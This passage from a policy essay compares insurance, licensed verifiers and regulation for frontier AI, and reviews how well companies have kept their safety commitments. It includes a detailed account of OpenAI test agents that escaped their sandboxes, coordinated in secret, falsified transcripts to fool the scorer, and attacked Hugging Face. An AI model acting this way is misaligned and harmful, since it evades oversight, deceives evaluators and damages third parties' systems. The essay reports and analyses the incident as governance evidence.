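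Trout would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes specifically, through a single specialised insurer that they would ideally own together. Paying for one another's accidents would give them a reason to monitor one another. The law would forbid a developer from using a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the developer would then be judging its own risk. A broader requirement with limits of about $100 million would achieve much less, because insurers would compete on price, exclude the worst risks where the law let them, and wait to learn from claims how dangerous AI is. Trout works for an AI insurance company that could gain from such a law, though it did not fund the research.

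*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that AI law copy the American nuclear industry, where the operator alone is liable, without proof of fault, up to a limit. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so if the limit is higher than that and insurance covers the difference, victims receive more than they otherwise would. Any such scheme also needs a definition of what triggers a payment, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that insurers and developers may disagree over what counts as an AI incident.

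The bigger problem is that insurers may not want to insure frontier developers. Trout finds that insurers price known dangers fairly well, but that unforeseen ones, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, have caused ruinous losses and driven insurers out of the market. He expects insurers to refuse frontier developers, fill their policies with exclusions, or demand premiums above 10 percent of the cover, or more than $2 billion for a $20 billion policy. Tech Policy Press reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

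*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) suggests filling the gap with catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but lose them their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds bring in more capital, but investors, like insurers, need an estimate of the risk.

Trout hopes that preventing insurable disasters would also help prevent extinction, to the extent that they have the same causes. This seems plausible for biological weapons, since safeguards against an attack that kills thousands would also hinder one that could kill everyone. It is less convincing for misalignment, because an AI might behave well in every situation an insurer could learn from and still be dangerous once it became more powerful.

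Supporters of compulsory insurance agree with advocates of purely private efforts that people with their own money at stake judge precautions better than officials writing detailed rules. But they also agree with supporters of regulation that developers won't pay for harm to outsiders unless the law makes them.

### Private inspectors with a public licence

An independent verification organisation is a private body, usually licensed by government, that checks whether a developer's systems are safe enough. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has long argued for "regulatory markets" of such bodies, and Ball has proposed his own version. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned the idea into model legislation. In outline, it works like this:

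1. A government decides what outcome it wants, such as an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, and licenses organisations that are competent and independent enough to check for it.
2. A developer chooses one of these verifiers, pays it, and gives it access to models, records and staff.
3. The verifier examines the models by its own methods and reports what it finds.
4. If the developer does not fix a serious problem, the government can ask a court to intervene. It can also withdraw the licence of a verifier that does its job badly.

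When verification is voluntary, a developer that passes gains a better reputation and some protection in court. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for lesser harms. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers and require a report at least every six months.

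Supporters think this division of labour suits a technology that changes quickly. A legislature can decide how much risk to accept without knowing how to test a model, and verifiers can change their tests as models change. Fathom wants verifiers to examine the models, much as a crash test examines a car, and not just check a company's paperwork. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Hadfield adds that the work would attract talent and investment to the science of measuring AI risk. She writes that tens of billions of dollars go into building AI and a "rounding error" into overseeing it.

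Existing laws also have a gap that verifiers could fill. The laws require developers to publish safety plans but, as Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, include no way to check in advance that developers follow them. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) cite the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, which the public knows about only because the companies disclosed them. Freedman has a stake in the answer because he co-founded Fathom, but the problem is real, since even where the law requires companies to report incidents, a company that hides one also hides the fact that it broke the law.

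### The credit-rating problem

In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, published on the blog Truth on the Market in May 2026, Stout (2026) argues that the model is less private than it looks, because verifiers need licences, access to secret systems, and the power to demand information and suspend certificates. Stout thinks this reorganises state oversight around a new set of intermediaries instead of replacing it. He concedes that in simulations verification seems to make companies address the underlying problems and not just defend themselves.

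He also worries that verifiers would depend on the companies they assess, and compares the verifiers to credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

AI verifiers could face an even stronger temptation to be lenient. Suppose a verifier worth $500 million earns $20 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep that client for ten years. Failing the developer's model could cost the verifier $200 million in fees. If it passes a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would ruin the verifier, its expected loss is only $5 million. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a rare catastrophe is a weak deterrent compared with the loss of regular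 fees. Bad credit ratings came to light within a few years, whereas a careless verifier might approve dangerous models for decades before anything went wrong.

One remedy is to stop developers from choosing their verifiers. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a common fund that selects and pays the verifiers. Each company would contribute perhaps 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would remove most of the temptation in the example, although developers might try to influence whoever ran it.

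LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory insurance instead, because an insurer loses its own capital if it misjudges the risk. That is an advantage over a verifier that risks only its fees and reputation. But developers normally choose and pay their insurers too, and insurers competing for customers may also become lenient. Trout's single mutual insurer would avoid that competition.

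Stout would rather direct policy at particular dangerous abilities and at who can use them. Providers could watch for suspicious use and check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive abilities, as banks do with account holders. He also wants defensive AI to spread widely and fears that licensed intermediaries would slow it down. His approach suits misuse, which he considers the main concern, but it offers little against misalignment, because checking customers' identities does not stop a model from evading its developer's control.

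People who favour verification agree with supporters of a purely private approach that specialists outside government understand AI better and can adapt faster. They also agree with supporters of regulation that developers cannot be the judges of their own safety. Both claims seem sound, but a verifier might still be dishonest to avoid losing a client.

### Preparing to regulate

Private inspectors still need someone to license and supervise them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) use this point to argue that governments should start building their abilities now, even though it is too early for most rules. They think that AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, but that nobody knows what its dangers will be or how best to control them. Because AI has such military importance, it will eventually need some government oversight,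 and a competent agency takes years to build.

They distrust early rules because legislators predict technology badly and laws are hard to change. In 1992, for instance, the US Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Their proposals are meant to add to what a government knows and can do, at almost no cost to developers:

- Developers would report sensitive test results to an agency and publish what is safe to share. An abandoned federal rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.
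- Auditors would check that developers' safety plans are adequate and that developers follow them.
- Employees could report serious dangers without retaliation, even when nobody has broken a law.
- Agencies would pay more for AI experts, and could call on a reserve of private specialists in an emergency.
- Regulators would decide which models a law covers and update the definition. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

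Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of improving such a transition would justify a measure that would probably waste money. This is a reasonable way to think about budgets, but an agency that hires a good safety researcher may be hiring that person away from an AI developer.

Stronger rules would come only if they proved necessary. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect when a specified event happens, but they don't specify the event. This is the weakest part of the plan, because the danger may become obvious only when it is too late for even a well-informed agency to act.

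Proposals that combine private and public action share a premise with the case for private action alone, that governments cannot yet write good rules and may do harm by trying. They also share the main premise of the case for regulation, that only a government can force a company to comply with terms that other companies have agreed to and it has not.

### Can a government be trusted to wait?

Winter and Bullock address the worry that officials will use new powers too early. They rely on oversight by elected politicians, and point out that most of their measures let a government gather information but not give orders. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, citing the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company over a contract negotiation. In a real emergency,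 however, people might want the government to have those same powers.

Separating the government's access to information from its authority over companies helps only up to a point, because a government that learns which company has the most capable model also learns which one is worth controlling. Leaving out new emergency powers also doesn't remove existing ones, which were the kind involved in the Anthropic dispute. Narrow new powers, with a stated trigger, an expiry date and quick court review, might be safer than broad ones written for other purposes, provided the law also stopped officials from using the broad ones instead. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. The safety of that power would depend largely on who decides that a risk is imminent.

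Other checks would apply to the government's own use of AI. Winter and Bullock suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the executive to get approval from Congress before deploying AI in certain high-risk ways. Such checks are weakest when one party controls both the executive and Congress, and they don't protect a developer from pressure applied in private.

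### Ball's buffer against the state

Ball is even more worried about the government. According to 80,000 Hours, he spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan. He fears that early attempts at governance could lock in a bad outcome. His greatest fear is that the national security agencies will realise what frontier AI can do and keep it for themselves, which would give them an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the benefits.

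Many libertarians respond to this fear by denying that AI poses catastrophic risks. Ball thinks that would delay government intervention only briefly, because no government will ignore a model that its enemies could use as a weapon. He would give the state a limited role before it takes an unlimited one. Private institutions would act as intermediaries between the government and developers, and would manage catastrophic risks well enough that officials had less reason to take over. He borrows a phrase from Tyler Cowen, who wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that give governments some control but not too much.

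Like supporters of purely private efforts, Ball distrusts the state and is confident that existing law and private initiative can handle AI's everyday problems. Like supporters of regulation, he accepts that catastrophic risks are externalities that markets handle badly, and that defending against them is part of the state's purpose. Winter and Bullock want a stronger public agency so that the state can act well when it must, whereas Ball wants private institutions partly to limit the state's involvement. The two plans are compatible because Ball's institutions would need a competent agency to license them.

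Ball's plan covers misuse but not an AI that turns against humanity on its own. When Congressman Beyer asked why he doubted that danger, Ball replied on Hyperdimensional that alignment had gone better than many researchers expected, and that companies would protect their trade secrets by limiting what their AI agents know. He also thinks that greater intelligence helps a great deal with practical problems, but not infinitely. He made an exception for biology, where he could imagine AI designing a weapon that wiped out humanity.

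These reasons justify doubt but not reassurance, because progress on today's models is weak evidence about much more capable ones, as Hubinger and Lindsey have both warned while working at Anthropic. Limits on what an agent knows also work only while the agent respects them. Ball's private institutions could test for loss of control as well as misuse at little extra cost. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk already includes a model that evades its developer's control.

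One reader doubted that any official or semi-official body could reduce the risks, because governments rarely act on uncertain future dangers until a disaster forces them to. The reader still thought Ball's institutions might help spot danger early. But a private institution that found a dangerous model could only raise the alarm. If the developer ignored it, a court or an official would have to stop the release.

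## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

The need for government action depends partly on how companies behave when nobody can compel them. Frontier developers have made public promises about safety since 2023. Most of the record since then comes from the companies themselves, so it is easier to see what they have promised than what they have done.

### Marks for the White House promises

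Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments are worded too loosely to score directly, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insiders who might steal or leak its models. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

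The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

These scores don't measure how much the promises changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to what the White House asked for. If a company kept a promise just by continuing its existing practices, the promise did not improve safety.

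The companies did worst at protecting model weights. They had promised to secure unreleased weights against hackers, watch for insider threats, and give access only to staff who need it. The average score was 17 percent (one passage in the paper gives 22.9, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure). The highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two of the three indicators. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Some of the zeros mean little, because several signatories mostly don't develop models and may have few weights to guard.

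The results for other promises suggest that companies most readily keep the ones that also help their business. All 16 companies published what their models can do, which also promotes the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The highest average, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no models that generate either.

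### What published evidence can show

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to report on their models' abilities and safety, but they had not agreed to publish any other evidence. A company with excellent security might not describe it publicly, since the details would help thieves. The 17 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how well companies guard their weights. It is still a bad sign, because at least one company published evidence for each of the three indicators.

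Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the low score on bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, because a bounty works only if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero.

Published evidence can also make a company look better than it is, since a document may describe a safeguard that staff ignore. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. Wang and colleagues also excluded leaks and press reports. This was fair to the companies, which could all control what they published, but a company caught breaking a promise would lose no marks unless it had published the evidence itself.

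*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the companies had promised in the first place. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

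Anthropic's score of 34 percent means that its framework contained about a third of what the researchers would expect from mature risk management, not that it kept a third of its promises. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
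|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score without inventing anything new. The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could adopt methods that other industries have long used. Seven of the twelve frameworks contained nothing about internal audits.

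Vague wording is a bigger problem than the low totals. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, so an outsider could never show that the company had broken its word. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several judge their risk relative to their competitors', which would let standards slip across the industry. On loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear explanation.

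Both studies are already dated. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, and Anthropic has since rewritten the framework that scored best. That framework has the longest history, and Anthropic has published most of the changes and its reasons for them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework. It set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a package of safeguards that Anthropic had to have in place before its models reached certain dangerous abilities. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

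Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the clause became broader. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI might help prevent. The much broader second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

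The table lists the main changes, mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities. |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | It tests models every six months instead of every three, and broadens the escape clause. |
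| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | It drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance. |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | It excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security must stop. |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | It drops the promise to pause, and starts publishing regular Risk Reports and safety goals. |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | It states that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. |
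| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | It lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews. |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | It revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | It revises the threshold for automated AI research, and gives fewer staff the unredacted Risk Reports. |

Some early policy changes followed lapses. Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year. For instance, the company finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter deadline had made staff rush. The longer interval may well have led to better tests, but nobody outside the company had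 a say in the change.

The promise also produced safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections, which include automatic filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was not sure that its models had reached the threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company says the policy pushed it to build better filters at a reasonable cost.

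In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a foreign government. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting round the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but a standard is worth less to outsiders if the company can narrow it in the month it takes effect.

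### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

One of Anthropic's three reasons for the February 2026 rewrite was that it could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which left the size of the risk unclear. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the results arrived. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could not persuade them with uncertain results.

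Another reason was political, as governments had moved slowly and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, Anthropic doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. The research institute RAND has defined a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and describes it as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

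The collective-action problem was behind all this. Anthropic now argues that pausing while other developers continue could leave the world less safe. Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version, and his 2024 paper had suggested escape clauses for this kind of situation.

The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It keeps the ASL-3 protections in the first group, but security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also publishes a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that covers its public models and some internal ones. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, it met its goal of having an automated system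 for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. Such a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons or AI.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained.
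- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions, and will delay until it does.

Neither covers the most likely case, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but in this case the public has to rely on the company's judgement when competition is most likely to affect it.

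### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive as they studied it. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny that an alarming Risk Report will not bring. They also worry that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review only in narrow circumstances.

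In Anthropic's favour, they point out that it kept its existing safeguards and that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They prefer an honest withdrawal of the promise to keeping it and relying on the escape clause, which would have given Anthropic a reason to play down how much its models added to the danger. But they add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

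Some people have accused Anthropic of making the promise look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that it gave this impression and failed to correct it. On a strict reading, Anthropic withdrew the promise without breaking it. Anthropic writes that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful rivals carried on. Neither its announcement nor Williams and Freund's account describes a model it trained in breach of the promise. Still, anyone who took a job at Anthropic or argued against regulation because they believed the company would stop on its own can no longer rely on that promise.

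The timing of another change also supports the critics. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. The practical loss could be small, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model and its Risk Reports may include some of the same information, but the company still removed the requirement just as it was about to apply.

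Those who favour private action can point to filters that Anthropic built without a legal requirement and still uses. For those who favour regulation, the best evidence is the company's conclusion that it could not keep its most ambitious promise alone. Anthropic now writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers. People who distrust governments can reply that the plan failed partly because Anthropic had counted on governments to act, and they mostly didn't.

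Version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page. Anthropic would count its one remaining threshold for AI research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress sped up dramatically, probably because of automation. Under version 3.4, even an enormous speedup in research from AI tools would not meet the second test if other obstacles held overall progress steady. The company says, plausibly, that the threshold has proven difficult to define. This is also another case of a developer deciding what its own promise means after it has begun to approach the limit.

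### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The incident provided evidence of how OpenAI's precautions work in practice, which a study of documents cannot provide.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got them looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, had set up a shared message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

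The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had found a way to generate the flags within hours, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't earned. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to fool it. Some learned to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. This is worrying for any precaution that depends on reading what an AI appears to have done.

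OpenAI states in its technical report on the attack that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, obtained passwords and other credentials for its live systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

### Which precautions applied

OpenAI deliberately ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products, because the test was meant to measure the most a model could do. The agents also lacked the standard instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that customers' versions have. OpenAI later ran the review system on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions.

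With those safeguards off, safety depended mainly on isolation. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without direct internet access. But all the agents could reach Artifactory, a program from which they downloaded software packages, and they used it to leave one another notes and to get onto the internet. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly on agents that write code for its staff. OpenAI says the expanded version it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI had a method that could have prevented the attack but was not using it where it was most needed.

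It also missed several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run reach the internet through Artifactory. | Around this time, an internal team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the research network. | Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that there is no need to stop the test. |
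| 4 and 5 July | Heavy use by the agents crashes Artifactory, and staff find that someone has taken administrator control. | OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory, blocks the flaws it has found, and resumes hacking tests on 7 July. |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents find a new way out and attack Hugging Face. | OpenAI does not detect the attack. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems. | OpenAI gets in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. |
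| 19 to 21 July | A security tool detects agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. | OpenAI stops the tests, links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and informs the public. |

In early July, the managers responsible for handling incidents did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The company failed to act on information it already had. This kind of failure is the hardest for outsiders to detect in advance, because the sandbox, the alarms and the incident team were all in place on paper. OpenAI had also ranked first in Wang and colleagues' study.

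OpenAI's public promises hardly covered the problem. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would test its models for hacking abilities, and it was doing that when the agents escaped. Many of its other promises concern products before release, but an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. The promise to protect unreleased weights does apply to internal models, but it guards against thieves and disloyal staff. It doesn't address what a model might do to other people's computers during a test.

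### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of making the connection, although Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier. OpenAI then brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days in all at its offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning. OpenAI extended their access twice when they asked for more complete data. METR accepted no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

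On 26 August, METR and OpenAI published their reports. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) noted that before the outside investigation, people had thought one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI's own report includes some embarrassing details, such as the decision in June not to stop the test. The same day, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) listed what the company still hadn't disclosed.

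OpenAI kept a good deal of control over the outside investigation. It chose the dates that METR would examine, and could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the work. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report indicates. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response and planned remedies. METR could therefore explain how the agents behaved, but the public has mainly OpenAI's word on whether the company should have stopped them sooner.

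METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that while drafting and negotiating the report it was aware that it might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its findings, but an investigator has a reason to be lenient if the company can decline to invite it again, much like a verifier that fears losing a client.

### Good practice and its price

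The best evidence that voluntary commitments spread good practice is that other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, and eleven companies have now followed Anthropic. Some also built filters like those in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard to guard against biological weapons. Several governments have since made frameworks a legal requirement, with the voluntary ones as a model.

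Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the person to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because the companies all compete for the same researchers, but Amodei has an interest in believing it. Mowshowitz (2026), replying in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the effect but suspects that some applicants name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic is drawing its competitors into a race towards superintelligence, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

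Stelling and colleagues' figures suggest that the best practices do not spread very far between companies. Combining the practices already in different companies' frameworks gives a score of 54 percent, but the median score was 18 percent. Publishing a framework is easier than giving an executive the power to overrule a launch, and only Anthropic described such a risk officer in detail.

Companies have been least reliable where a promise costs a lot or slows them down. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could afford but dropped the promise that might have forced it to stop. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after it found that agents had taken over part of its research system. Cost is only part of the explanation. Anthropic could not have kept a promise to provide security against the most capable state hackers, because no company can currently buy such security at any price. OpenAI's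 staff probably misjudged the danger in June, since stopping one test would have been only a small setback.

Reliance on promises has continued despite the failures of 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement at the end of September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord does provide some evidence for Amodei's theory. Earlier that autumn, he had committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and he writes that the accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

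Anthropic has also now voluntarily delayed training a model, though it no longer promises to do so. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company was moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

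This counts against the view that companies never slow down without a law. Six weeks is a real concession when the leading developers are only months apart. But Anthropic was under pressure. More than 100 protesters had gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei also wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic itself will try waiting only 14 days. That is roughly what one would expect from a company willing to wait longer provided its rivals do too.

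Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought a safer model would be worth more, or that six weeks would do no harm. One morning's trading in a newly listed company isn't enough to tell which. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A longer delay would be a harder test, particularly if a competitor released a stronger model in the meantime.

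## What nuclear power, aviation and environmental law show

Frontier AI has a short history, so both sides also argue from older industries. Tabarrok uses nuclear technology and American environmental law as warnings about government, while Yudkowsky cites nuclear arms control as a success of law. Supporters of voluntary safety efforts point to how nuclear operators learn from each other's mistakes, and how airlines do the same.

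### Bombs and power stations

As Tabarrok points out, governments held back civilian nuclear power while racing to build nuclear weapons, but the dates don't suggest that one caused the other. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, nine years before Congress let private companies own reactors. Its stockpile peaked in 1967 at about 31,000 warheads, more than a decade before the Three Mile Island accident led to much stricter rules for power stations. The example is good evidence that regulating companies doesn't restrain militaries, but not that it encourages them to build weapons.

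That accident was the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, reports that 100 plants were cancelled afterwards and no new licence was issued for 32 years, although plants already under construction still opened. Regulation was only part of the reason. Orders had dried up before the accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected and borrowing had become expensive. Still, some of the reactors that were never built would have replaced coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity through air pollution. To the extent that safety rules prevented those reactors from being built, the rules probably caused deaths, which supports Tabarrok's wider distrust of regulation.

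Trout instead draws the lesson that one company's accident can ruin the prospects of a whole industry. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, and anti-nuclear movements gained strength as far away as Germany and Switzerland. An AI company that wants light regulation therefore has a reason to want its competitors to be careful.

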